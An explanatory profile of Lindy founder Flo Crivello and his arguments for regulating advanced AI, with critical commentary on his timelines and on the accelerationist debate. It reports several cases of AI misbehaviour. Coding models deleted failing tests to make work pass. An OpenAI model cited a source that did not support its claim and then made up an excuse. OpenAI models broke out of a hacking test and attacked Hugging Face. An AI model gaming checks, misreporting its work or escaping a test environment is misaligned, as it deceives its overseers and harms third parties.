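# Flo Crivello on AI risk and regulation

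## Who Flo Crivello is and what his company does

Florent "Flo" Crivello is a French-born entrepreneur in San Francisco and the founder and chief executive of Lindy. The company sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out office work, such as scheduling meetings or answering support tickets, with some freedom in how they do it. Crivello also argues about AI policy, mostly on podcasts and on X. He is a libertarian who wants less regulation of almost everything, but he wants governments to regulate advanced AI because he thinks it might kill everyone.

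### From Uber to Lindy

Crivello grew up in France and moved to California at twenty to work as a software engineer at a San Francisco startup, according to the job board We Work Remotely, which had him on its podcast. He joined Uber in 2015. The conference organiser AI Engineer says in its profile *Flo Crivello* that he moved from engineering into product management there to prepare for starting a company. According to Product School's *Florent Crivello*, in 2018 he helped found Uber Works, a staffing agency on Uber's model that grew past $10 million in annual revenue, and he built up the programme under which gig workers charged Uber's bikes and scooters.

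Crivello founded his first company, Teamflow, in 2020 to sell a virtual office. The idea came from a 2018 outage that left his Uber team coordinating through scattered calls and messages. (We Work Remotely gives 2022 as the year he left Uber to start the company, which cannot be right, because Teamflow raised $35 million in July 2021, a round covered in The Hustle's *Teamflow wants to make virtual collaboration feel more like the office*.) Each worker appeared as a video bubble on a floor plan, could hear only the people whose bubbles were near, and dragged their own bubble over to a colleague to talk. Crivello later had second thoughts about remote work and brought Lindy's staff together in San Francisco.

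Teamflow turned into Lindy. The two products belong to one legal entity, and AI Engineer's *AI assistants and workflow automation* puts its total funding at $52 million by July 2025, much of it raised for Teamflow. So when Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced Lindy in March 2023 as a startup with $50 million in funding, much of that money had been invested in virtual offices.

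By then Crivello had followed AI for more than ten years. In that first conversation, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Assistant Revolution with Flo Crivello of Lindy.AI*, he told Labenz that he had almost started a company on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but held off because it did not feel ready. Work on Lindy began at the end of 2022. He announced the product a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, which his team had already been building on for a month.

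### What he means by an agent

In June 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Living Lindy*, Labenz asked Crivello to define an agent. Crivello said the definition doesn't matter much, then gave the one he likes, which comes from Harrison Chase, the founder of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Chase defines an agent as software in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) decides at least part of the control flow, which is the order in which a program takes its steps and the tests that determine which branch it follows. A programmer writes all of that beforehand in ordinary software, whereas the model in an agent picks some of the steps after reading its input.

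This makes being an agent a matter of degree. It also sets a low bar, as Labenz pointed out, since a workflow that leaves a single choice to the model would qualify, while a stricter definition requires the program to decide for itself when to stop. Crivello uses agents from both ends of the range. He told the hosts of Latent Space's *Agents @ Work* that he has some holiday flats in the south of France. When a booking email arrives, one of his agents always follows the same two steps, checking that it is a reservation and then copying the dates, the amount and the number of travellers into a spreadsheet. Another agent looks for new episodes of his favourite podcasts every Monday. They aren't all listed in one place, so he lets the model choose where to search, such as YouTube or iTunes, and has it send him summaries.

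His best example involves two agents. One joins his video meetings and takes notes. If he decides during a job interview to turn the candidate down, he waits until the candidate has left the call, then tells the note-taker aloud that they should pass on this person and send an email. The note-taker messages a second agent, which he calls his Chief of Staff and which has instructions for handling rejections. The second agent waits a couple of days before sending the email, and if a recruiter introduced the candidate, it writes to the recruiter too. Crivello admitted that this would sound like a toy, but he uses it every week.

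He was wary, though, of building much out of agents that talk to other agents. Lindy experimented early on with tools that were themselves agents, but gave up because getting one agent to work was hard enough, and this approach required two that also had to communicate. The tool a Lindy agent uses to search the web is, he said, "literally a Google search".

### How the product changed

In March 2023, Lindy was at the far open end of that range. A user typed a goal into a text box, and the model wrote a small program for that task, ran it and discarded it. If asked to schedule half an hour with Labenz, it would read Crivello's calendar, email Labenz some free times, wait for the reply and put the meeting in both calendars. Crivello compared such programs to disposable pens and said an app that cost $10,000 or more to build would soon cost a few cents.

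That November the product was still in a private beta so closed that Labenz had not managed to try it. In 2025, Crivello said that the first agents "really didn't work", that GPT-3.5, the model they ran on, was "profoundly dumb", and that GPT-4 was a real improvement but cost too much. The early models could also take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. By late 2024, Lindy's standing instructions to its agents were longer than that.

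So in 2024 the company rebuilt the product from scratch as Lindy on Rails. Crivello explained the change to Latent Space with an example. In the old version, users asked the model to check a support desk's knowledge base before answering a customer's ticket, but it might not do so. In the new one, they laid the steps out on screen, and the program always consulted the knowledge base before the model wrote an answer. The company made the change partly for reliability and partly because people are bad at writing instructions. Crivello estimated that about 60 or 70 percent of what users typed into the text box meant nothing even to a human reader.

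By June 2025 customers could choose how tightly to constrain their agents, and as the models improved, the product moved back towards giving agents more freedom. With version 3.0 a user could describe an agent in a sentence and have the software build it. Lindy already offered over 6,000 connections to other programs, and this version also gave agents their own cloud computers so they could use applications that no connection covered. In February 2026 the company launched an assistant meant to act without waiting for a prompt, according to Product Hunt's *Lindy*.

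Lindy Teammate, a single agent that a whole team shares in the workplace chat program Slack, followed in July 2026. Crivello argues for it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* by saying that agents now lack context more than intelligence. He says that even the mathematician John von Neumann would be less useful on his first day at your company than an ordinary colleague, because he would know nothing about your work. Teammate therefore begins by reading the company's Slack history, which is about three to five million tokens for a team of twenty that has used Slack for a few years. A separate memory agent then runs about every fifteen minutes and updates a set of text files, which customers can open and correct. In 2024, Crivello was still deleting his agent's memories by hand because having too many confused it.

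The harder problem is that a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and a single result from a company database may be a hundred thousand tokens long. Lindy keeps the full result with a sub-agent and gives the main agent a summary and a way to retrieve the detail. The engineers call these stores context buckets and arrange them in a tree with a hundred branches at every node. Two levels down, there are 10,000 buckets of 200,000 tokens each, which puts two billion tokens within two calls to a model.

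Lindy advertises more than 5,000 teams as users. It loses money on Teammate, its AI employee, for now. Crivello said that an AI employee still costs more than a human one, "but not for very long", and that venture capital covers the difference. Teammate would lose more without cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a kind of model he wants the United States to ban. Lindy builds its products on general models that other companies train, which the industry calls working at the application layer, and some of those companies now sell such products too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its own virtual employee for Slack a few weeks before Teammate came out (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*).

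### His politics and the two camps

In November 2023 Labenz asked Crivello where, AI aside, he was an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to move faster and with fewer restraints. "Pretty much everywhere", he answered, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*. He called himself a libertarian and said he had seen cartels and regulatory capture, where established firms or interest groups bend regulation to protect themselves from competition, during his time at Uber. He said the world is "rotten" with such groups, including unions and public bodies as much as companies, and that they will shrink the pie if it gets them a bigger slice. He welcomed looser immigration rules, having had his own interview for American citizenship the day before, and was annoyed that a single incident had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the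 road. "I'm largely in the e/acc camp," he said, but he added that something very dangerous was happening with AI.

E/acc, short for effective accelerationism, is a movement that wants faster technological progress, including in AI, with little regulation. It lives mostly online, caught on in 2023 and is strong among technology founders and investors. Its best-known supporter is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Crivello says he understands Andreessen's hatred of regulation but rejects his view of AI. E/acc also has a cosmic side, and Crivello himself describes the history of the universe as matter organising itself into ever more complex forms, with AI as the newest. He cites a book on thermodynamics that e/acc people love to quote, and Labenz told him he was sounding very e/acc. The magazine article *Can Humanity Survive AI* is more critical, finding in the movement a mix of "cultish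 scientism, hypercapitalism, and the naturalistic fallacy", which is the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural.

The opposing camp, usually called AI safety, worries about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its future in some other way. Much of its work is on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Many AI researchers share the worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

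Both camps argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Crivello uses both terms loosely. In June 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*, he said he no longer separated them as firmly, because an AGI could do AI research and so produce an ASI soon after. In July 2026 he complained that "AGI" no longer means anything, since current models are superhuman in many ways and stupid in others, but in the same conversation he said that "we have AGI". Readers have to work out from context what he means by the term each time.

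### Where his views are on record

Crivello posts on X as @Altimor, the name of an elf magician he played in Dungeons & Dragons as a boy. His arguments are easier to follow in long recorded conversations, six of which matter most.

| Date | Podcast | Occasion and main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | Announcement of Lindy; assistants, competition, jobs |
| November 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | President Biden's executive order on AI; regulation, AI as a form of life |
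| June 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*; the path to AGI, China |
| Autumn 2024 | Latent Space | The rebuilt Lindy; European technology, free speech, safety |
| June 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | The state of AI agents, with safety near the end |
| July 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution | Launch of Lindy Teammate; a ban on Chinese models |

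Labenz introduced the June 2025 episode as Crivello's sixth, so two more episodes exist from before that date. *Evolution of intelligence, Digital life, AGI* (Joshi, 2023) is a half-hour conversation from November 2023 that covers much of what Crivello discussed with Labenz in the same season. Chroma's *Flo Crivello on Building Lindy.AI* (2024) is about the practical side of building agents.

In January 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published *Special*, which is probably a repeat of the November 2023 conversation and should not count as a second occasion on which he said these things. Labenz is again the interviewer, and the same subjects come up in the same order, from self-driving-era complaints about progress to a kill switch for AI chips and cooperation with China. Most of them come up four to seven minutes earlier in *Special*, as they would if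 someone had cut the introduction and the advertisements, though AI as a new form of life comes up less than a minute earlier.

Software produced at least some of the transcripts, and they contain errors. In the June 2025 transcript, Labenz greets a guest called "Cremelo", and the November 2023 transcript prints a long answer twice in slightly different words. The choice of host matters more than these errors. Labenz describes Crivello and himself as longtime libertarians, and in 2023 and 2024 they agreed on most of what they discussed, so Crivello seldom had to defend his fears about AI against someone who did not share them. Their sharpest disagreement came in July 2026, over the Chinese models.

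## Why he thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe

Across several conversations, Crivello argues that nothing in physics stops AI from far outgrowing human intelligence. He also argues that an AI that can help with AI research can improve itself, which he expects to happen within years, and that nobody has yet solved alignment. Separately, he worries that people will use powerful AI to hurt each other, a concern that doesn't depend on the other claims. These claims vary a good deal in strength, and the most sweeping one adds the least support to his case.

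### A new form of life

Crivello told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2023 that he means it "pretty literally" when he calls AI a new form of life. He describes a progression that began just after the Big Bang, when there were only subatomic particles. These formed atoms, then molecules, and after a few generations of exploding stars came RNA and DNA, cells, multicellular organisms and brains. Because humans are an enormous leap from bacteria, he sees no reason why something else couldn't be as great a leap from humans. He told Joshi that life is something that can grow, reproduce and evolve, and that AI seems to meet all three criteria.

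Whether AI counts as alive is debatable, since people and their data centres do the copying and developers choose which versions survive. The label also matters little to Crivello's argument, because moss is alive and harmless, while a computer worm does damage without being alive. Consciousness doesn't matter to his argument either. When Labenz asked whether it makes a difference if it feels like something to be GPT-4, Crivello answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, because he thinks nobody can measure subjective experience.

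The story supports one modest conclusion, that human intelligence is not a physical maximum. It doesn't show when the next step will come, and it gives no reason to think that step will harm the previous one. Atoms, for example, were not harmed by joining into molecules. This is why e/acc supporters can tell the same story optimistically. Crivello also doesn't treat the progression as inevitable. He cited the Middle Ages and North Korea as proof that people can stop progress.

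He gave Joshi a shorter argument for the danger, which is that intelligence made humans the dominant species, they are now building something orders of magnitude more intelligent, and it is hard to find a smarter species under the control of a dumber one. This argument is better, but the comparison is loose. Natural selection gave every species its drives, whereas an AI gets whatever drives it has from training that people design. So the comparison suggests that AI would win a conflict with humans, but it doesn't show whether there would be one, since that depends on alignment.

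### An AI that improves itself

For the November 2023 conversation, Crivello defined AGI narrowly as a "seed AI", one that can improve itself repeatedly. It only has to be good enough at software engineering, chip design or AI research to make a positive difference to its own development, and it need not match even the average human. In the example he gave Joshi, the first version takes a day to build its successor, the next takes 20 hours, the one after that perhaps 12, and eventually each step takes milliseconds.

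In such an explosion, if the first version took 24 hours and each later one took five-sixths as long as the one before, an endless series of them would take 24 ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 144 hours, or six days. But the result depends on the intervals shrinking, and "good enough" does not guarantee that. An AI can help build its successor while each further improvement gets harder to find, and then the intervals grow. Crivello's description of the process as "going super critical" is apt, because a nuclear chain reaction runs away only if each split atom causes, on average, more than one further split.

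Labenz described an experiment in which researchers, at Microsoft as he recalled, took a simple program that improves other programs and ran it on itself repeatedly. It came up with some advanced search methods but then stopped getting much better, because it couldn't change the training of the underlying model. Labenz thought this supported Crivello's view, since an AI company can change that training. The experiment is also an example of real self-improvement levelling off.

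In 2023 Crivello thought GPT-4 already provided the main ingredient for AGI. He said the remaining gap "is not research, it's engineering", and that this engineering sits outside the model. He compared AGI to Bitcoin, which people could have built years earlier with the same technology. Researchers were finding that GPT-4 did better when simply told to take a step back. In NVIDIA's Eureka project, it wrote better scoring rules for training robot hands than human experts did. Lindy was writing some of its own connections to other software.

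Labenz wasn't persuaded that GPT-4 had the core of an AGI. People kept pointing out that it couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He found that sort of objection a bit lame, but he wondered whether the failure meant it had a poor model of the world.

Crivello answers the sceptics by granting most of their case for the sake of argument. He supposes that the model understands nothing and only fills in between examples from its training data. If each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, the model performs well where the points are dense and much worse than a person beyond them. He calls the well-covered region the convex hull, which in geometry is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. He uses the term loosely, because his argument is about density and a hull can have large empty stretches inside it.

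Crivello argued that the region covered by a model's training data contains the sum of human knowledge, so a system that had read every paper in AI, mathematics and biology could do useful research without leaving it. He added that prompting can extend the range of problems the model can handle, because asking it to restate a particular problem as a general one puts the problem in a form found in its training data. He concluded that "if GPT-4 is not a seed AI, for sure GPT-5 is one". Tic-tac-toe is an awkward case for this argument, though, since the internet is full of text about it.

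His later accounts count against the claim that only engineering remained. Lindy was doing that engineering, and it went so badly at first that the company rebuilt its product. By June 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution, he was crediting the newer models' reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and it took research. He was still partly right about the untapped ability. In July 2026 he said on the same podcast that a long prompt for checking each proposed action can make Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model outperform its stronger Opus.

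Something like his loop is also happening at Lindy, where the number of code changes and the size of each had tripled in three months, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. Engineers there work more and more on "the thing that is working on the thing". But the models still have a version of the tic-tac-toe problem. Crivello says a model can write 50,000 lines of code in one go and then tell you to walk to the car wash. Humans are useful because they make up for such failures. This partly supports Labenz's objection, because a loop that needs people to catch its silly mistakes can't run much faster than they do.

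### His timelines and how they have held up

By June 2024, when he discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Crivello had changed his mind about timing. He had been unsure whether takeoff, the climb from AGI to ASI, would take a day or ten years. He now thought it would take one to four years, because automation could multiply the available research effort a thousandfold. He had also come to think that if AGI did not arrive by about 2030 to 2032, it probably wouldn't arrive for another ten years.

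Although Crivello believes in exponential progress, the second change follows from the fact that companies can make each of the recent gains only once. They were spending far more on each training run, and they can't keep multiplying the bill once a run costs a trillion dollars. They were also using up the available data and collecting the easy gains from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and checks. Crivello estimated that three to six orders of magnitude of improvement were left, or a thousandfold to a millionfold.

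After that, progress would depend on better model designs and on Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. If chips double in power every two years, a tenfold gain takes six to seven years and a thousandfold gain about twenty. So most of the chance of AGI falls in the years when all the sources of growth are active at once.

Crivello didn't expect anyone to stop scaling AI early. He compared it to piling up laundry detergent that produced gold, and produced it faster as the pile grew, but would blow up the Earth once the pile reached some unknown height. He said there would always be a reason to add a little more, such as a cure for cancer. He was comfortable with two or three more orders of magnitude of scaling, but not with six or ten.

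| When | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Better than even odds of AGI in 2 to 8 years | Crivello declared AGI reached in July 2026, inside the window |
| November 2023 | ASI within 30 years | Still open |
| November 2023 | GPT-5 would "for sure" be a seed AI | True at most by his low bar; no runaway followed its release |
| June 2024 | GPT-5 in the third or fourth quarter of 2024 | Wrong: OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
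| June 2024 | Takeoff in 1 to 4 years | If it began in July 2026, it should end between mid-2027 and mid-2030 |
| June 2024 | All knowledge work automated in 5 to 10 years | Due between 2029 and 2034 |

The first row looks like a success, but how much of a success depends on the definition of AGI. Crivello told Joshi that the technical definition was being as good as the average human at roughly everything. A model that tells you to walk to the car wash when you want your car washed doesn't clearly meet that definition. He used a seed AI definition with Labenz in the same season, and his own examples suggest that GPT-4 already came close to meeting it in 2023. In June 2024 he talked mostly about automating knowledge work, which hasn't happened on anything like the scale he described. Labenz said in July 2026 that he would have expected higher unemployment by then, and Crivello had expected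 more disruption too. Crivello declared in that conversation that AGI had arrived, but he didn't say which of these meanings he had in mind.

He was right that AI would keep advancing, contrary to those who said in 2024 that it had hit a wall. In 2023 Labenz could think of perhaps one eureka moment from a general-purpose model. By July 2026 he treated such moments as routine in some fields, including work on open mathematical conjectures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that the models are becoming superhuman in many capabilities.

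Crivello doesn't extrapolate from every trend. In June 2025 Labenz brought up a graph from the evaluation group METR showing that the length of tasks agents complete half the time doubles about every seven months. Crivello agreed that this matched what he had seen, but he thought it dangerous to extrapolate from so few data points, whereas Moore's law has sixty years of data behind it and the gains from scaling up models had held over five to ten orders of magnitude.

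### Misuse

Crivello thinks people dismiss the risks of AI partly because they hear them all at once. If someone shows you good evidence that a killer is coming to your house tomorrow, but adds that a shark tornado is coming too, you will probably dismiss both. So he separates the risk that an AI goes rogue from the risk that people misuse it. He understands why sceptics doubt that an AI will go rogue, though he disagrees with them, but he can't see what there is to doubt about misuse.

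Crivello takes his argument from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some people have always wanted to kill, but very few can do it on a large scale, because the education that would make them capable also tends to socialise them and gives them better things to do, such as trading or starting companies. Exceptions like the Unabomber are so rare that people remember them decades later. AI can supply the capability without the education. Crivello likes the idea that a 17-year-old will soon command the equivalent of 10,000 employees from a bedroom, but the same change also equips people who want to do harm.

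Biology and computer security worry him most. In his example of a computer attack, hackers take down the power grid. Telephones, television and banks fail with it, so nobody knows what is happening. Transport stops too, and people begin to starve because cities depend on supplies from outside. Engineers restore the system and the hackers bring it down again, perhaps for two or three months. The attackers could be a hostile state or a group with a few hundred thousand dollars.

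Crivello argues that a technology need not help defence as much as attack, and that even if it helps defence more, defenders may be slow to use it. This is his reply to the usual argument that AI will also help the defenders. He suggests that hackers in Russia would adopt AGI before Bank of America or the Californian utility PG&E, and thinks the gap could be as long as a few years.

This is a serious point about institutions, but he offers no evidence for the size of the gap. A bank can benefit from AI without adopting it, because its software suppliers can use the same models to find flaws and send out fixes. His argument is strongest for old equipment that is hard to update. He also calls the grid attack "not existential". To get from misuse to extinction, he would need something like an engineered pandemic, and he named biology without working through that case. The grid example does show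 that AI could do terrible damage without having goals of its own.

### What the models have done since

In June 2025 Crivello said things were on track for the worst case. One of his complaints was that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would cite a paper that did not support its claim when asked for a source, and when challenged would reply that it had heard the claim in a corridor at a seminar. This behavior is strange, but it is weak evidence of danger because a system trained to produce plausible text may also produce plausible excuses.

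His better examples come from coding. When he asked a model to fix a failing test, it would delete the test, and when he reported a problem with a component, it would remove the component. He called this reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the designers did not intend. If training rewards a model for having no failing tests, deleting a test works as well as repairing the code. Early fears about AI grew out of reinforcement learning, where such cheating is common, and they seemed less relevant to chatbots that learned mainly from human examples. Then AI companies began using reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning and coding. Crivello thought the cheating should move people "a couple of points" towards the pessimists. That seems about right, because the cheating shows a gap between what people ask for and what a model pursues, though at very low stakes.

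In the same conversation, Crivello offered evidence against his own view. When Labenz asked whether Lindy's customers had run into such behaviour, he said they hadn't. He added that if someone had shown him the models of 2025 in 2019 or 2020, he would have wrongly expected "all hell to break loose". He suspected that people take time to learn how to exploit new systems, but said he might be missing something deeper about the world. If the first explanation is right, it weakens his grid argument, which relies on attackers being quick.

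Crivello was much more pessimistic in July 2026. He told Labenz that AGI had arrived, takeoff had begun, and nobody had solved alignment. He was reacting to an incident that month in which OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked the AI hosting firm Hugging Face, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Crivello called it the most concerning incident so far and said some of his friends at AI companies were panicking.

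The incident fits the pattern he had described a year earlier. According to Fortune (2026), the models had inferred that Hugging Face kept the solutions to the test, so the case looks like the deleted unit test, except that this time there was a real victim. OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might normally limit such attacks, and Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited. The case is therefore strong evidence that a capable model can do serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop one.

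### Why ten percent is enough

In late 2024, Crivello told Latent Space that his p(doom), his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, was about 10 percent, "insofar as I can quantify it, which I cannot". He gave the other 90 percent to a utopia without disease or scarcity, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. His estimate is not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the risk at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher, though it also points out that nobody has a scientific way to work out such odds.

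Crivello's argument doesn't depend on an exact probability of catastrophe. In June 2024 he argued that governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without first proving that they will happen. He appealed to expert opinion and also to expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction comes to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1 percent chance comes to 80 million. His argument doesn't depend on an exact date for AGI either. He regarded 15 or 20 years away as an upper bound, and companies routinely plan that far ahead.

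This is a good argument for spending a few billion dollars on the problem, which is how he framed it. It is less decisive for measures that would delay the utopia he thinks is far more likely, because the case for those depends not only on the size of the risk but also on how much each measure would reduce it and what its downsides would be.

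## Why he asks for regulation and his accelerationist peers do not

Crivello shares most of Marc Andreessen's view of government. In November 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that AI regulation would certainly produce cartels and that "we're going to screw up 90% of it". In June 2024 he called the state "the most evil institution we have out there". He still wants the state to regulate AI, because he thinks the alternative may be human extinction. He describes regulation as a last resort, and says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI risk, spent 10 or 15 years looking for a way to solve alignment without it before giving up.

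Crivello expects 90 percent of the rules to be botched, which makes his position harder to defend than he admits. The few good rules would have to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the harm from the bad ones, and some bad rules could increase the risk, for instance by giving control of AI to whichever company lobbies best. He says "it's all worth it" without comparing these benefits and harms.

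### The accelerationist case

Andreessen set out the opposing view in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI has no goals because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, not an animal that evolved a drive to survive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific because, he says, the people who hold it can't say what evidence would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was close.

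Andreessen's political argument comes from an old story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it sinful, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win such campaigns, even when the Baptists are sincere, and even when they are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger. He expects AI rules to shelter a few big companies from competition in the same way.

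Marc Andreessen also thinks that delaying AI kills people. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder", a line that Fortune (2023) singled out for criticism. He opposes even voluntary restraint. When a group backed by venture firms published a pledge on responsible AI, he answered "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023).

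Neither Crivello's claim that AI is alive nor Andreessen's point that it isn't settles much about the risk. The coding models that deleted failing tests pursued a result their users didn't want, whether or not they were alive. Such examples also partly meet Andreessen's demand for something testable, since researchers can count how often models do this and see whether the rate falls. But the examples don't show at what point such behaviour becomes catastrophic, so his question about how to recognise the danger zone is still a good one.

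### Capture, inevitability and the experts

Crivello responds to the regulatory capture argument by saying that the dates don't fit. OpenAI's founders started it on the premise that advanced AI could be dangerous, years before it had a product or a market to protect. If that was a scheme to capture a regulator, he said, it was "one hell of a plan". The timing is decent evidence that the founders were sincere, but it doesn't answer the point about Baptists and bootleggers, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still, once it is rich, prefer the rules that hurt its smaller rivals.

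He also accuses the critics of contradicting themselves, because they say that AI is inevitable and then complain that regulation would stop it. They could resolve the contradiction by saying that rules in one country might stop AI there while it continues elsewhere. The dispute would then depend on whether governments can coordinate. Crivello thinks they can, because there are few players and they deal with each other repeatedly, conditions that favor cooperation in game theory. He isn't entirely consistent about inevitability himself. Minutes earlier, he had consoled himself over the trouble with driverless cars by recalling a law that made someone walk in front of early automobiles with a flag, and had concluded that "you can't really stop progress".

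Crivello recalls an interview from between 2017 and 2020 in which Andreessen said that the people who understood AI weren't worried about it. Many of them later became worried. Crivello complained to The Cognitive Revolution in June 2024 that the sceptics hadn't changed their views at all and had just stopped mentioning experts. This is partly unfair to Andreessen, whose 2023 essay does mention them. Andreessen writes that some enjoy the importance of having built something terrible, that others are paid to be alarmed, and that the movement has become a cult. But none of this bears on whether they are right, and an argument from motives is awkward for Andreessen because his firm has put billions of dollars into AI companies, as Fortune (2024) pointed out.

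Crivello then overstated the agreement among researchers. He said there was now a consensus, that every one of the three or five most cited researchers was raising the alarm, and that people should politely ignore "deniers", as they do those who deny climate change. But prominent researchers were divided over California's AI bill a month later. Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters, and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li among its critics. A researcher can oppose a bill and still worry about AI, but LeCun has long dismissed the existential risk itself, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

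The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a better picture of expert opinion than any list of famous names. Just over half of the researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so a large minority put it lower. AI researchers are also making forecasts about systems that nobody has built, whereas climate scientists agree about warming they can measure. Crivello can fairly say that serious worry is now a mainstream view in the field. That is enough to support his argument that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but it does not justify ignoring LeCun.

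### SB 1047 and the break with Andreessen

California's SB 1047 tested the argument about capture in practice. Senator Scott Wiener got the idea for the bill from discussions at AI salons in San Francisco, according to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it. The bill would have required the makers of large models to test them for safety and reduce the risk of catastrophe. The June 2024 version covered only models above certain levels of computation and cost, according to *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, which Midha (2024) wrote for a16z. Developers would have had to certify before training that a model wouldn't enable serious harm, and would have been liable for what other people did with it, including with modified versions. Labenz didn't think this was a lot to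 ask, since the harms in question were mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

Most of the incumbents opposed the bill, which weakens the argument that it would have benefited them. Google told lawmakers that it would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop AI, and Meta also opposed it, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). In May 2023, Sam Altman had urged Congress to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2023), but OpenAI opposed this bill, a reversal that *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* discusses at length. Anthropic was the main exception, though it criticised the bill before backing it.

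This is better evidence against a plot by the big labs than OpenAI's founding date. But it doesn't show that small companies had nothing to fear. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Crivello, a startup founder himself, disagreed with most of his peers about the bill.

The state senate passed the bill in May 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. Fortune (2024) called the opposition campaign led by a16z's Martin Casado "a winning crusade". Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, then argued for basing AI policy on evidence instead of "existential angst".

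Crivello told Latent Space in late 2024 that he had come out in support of SB 1047 "a year and a half ago". That would be the spring of 2023, but Wiener didn't introduce the bill until February 2024. Crivello was probably mixing up his support for the bill with his earlier posts about AI safety, which he mentions alongside it. His support was fairly loose on the podcast in June 2024, when he said that, whatever one thought of the bill's details, it was "exactly the kind of conversation" people needed to have.

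Crivello said that Andreessen, an early booster who "really made my account" on Twitter, later blocked him. He attributes the block to his unpopular views on AI safety, though he is the only source for that explanation. He had expected it, but it hurt because he looks up to Andreessen. To explain why he had spoken up anyway, he said that French people like to claim at dinner that they would have resisted the Nazis, although most of the country did not. He added that a quarrel on Twitter is nothing like the war. His point was that someone who won't say what he thinks when the risk is small is unlikely to do so when the risk is great.

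### From forks to enriched uranium

Many people who dislike rules on AI models would accept rules on their uses, such as requiring a diagnostic program to satisfy medical regulators. Crivello argues that the case for regulating only the use of an object gets weaker as the object becomes more powerful. Nobody restricts the sale of forks, because it is enough to forbid stabbing people. An AR-15 rifle is more powerful, and he thinks the data show that strict control of its sale saves lives. Enriched uranium is more powerful still, and no government would let people buy as much as they liked provided they didn't make a bomb.

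Crivello also has a practical reason for regulating chips rather than applications. Very few companies make chips, whereas a thousand startups build applications and "any kid in their garage" can build another, so no inspector could keep up with them all.

The scale is a persuasive argument for tightening control as danger rises, but it doesn't show where today's AI belongs on it. Uranium also has a narrow set of buyers, whereas the same model may help a chemist find a drug and help somebody else make a poison, so restricting the model would sacrifice far more benefits. Rules for applications can also help, because the damage a model can do depends partly on what its users connect it to. Crivello admitted on Latent Space that it is "very self-serving" for the head of an application company to place the danger in the underlying models, though he said he struggled to see how Lindy itself could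 get out of hand.

### The 2023 executive order and its threshold

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. On Crivello's scale, this was like requiring people who buy uranium to fill out a form. He was pleasantly surprised. He had feared that people too old to understand the technology would write the rule, and that it would be something like requiring you to file a report if you install Microsoft Office in your AI. A threshold based on computation at least made sense to him, and he called the order "an encouraging first step".

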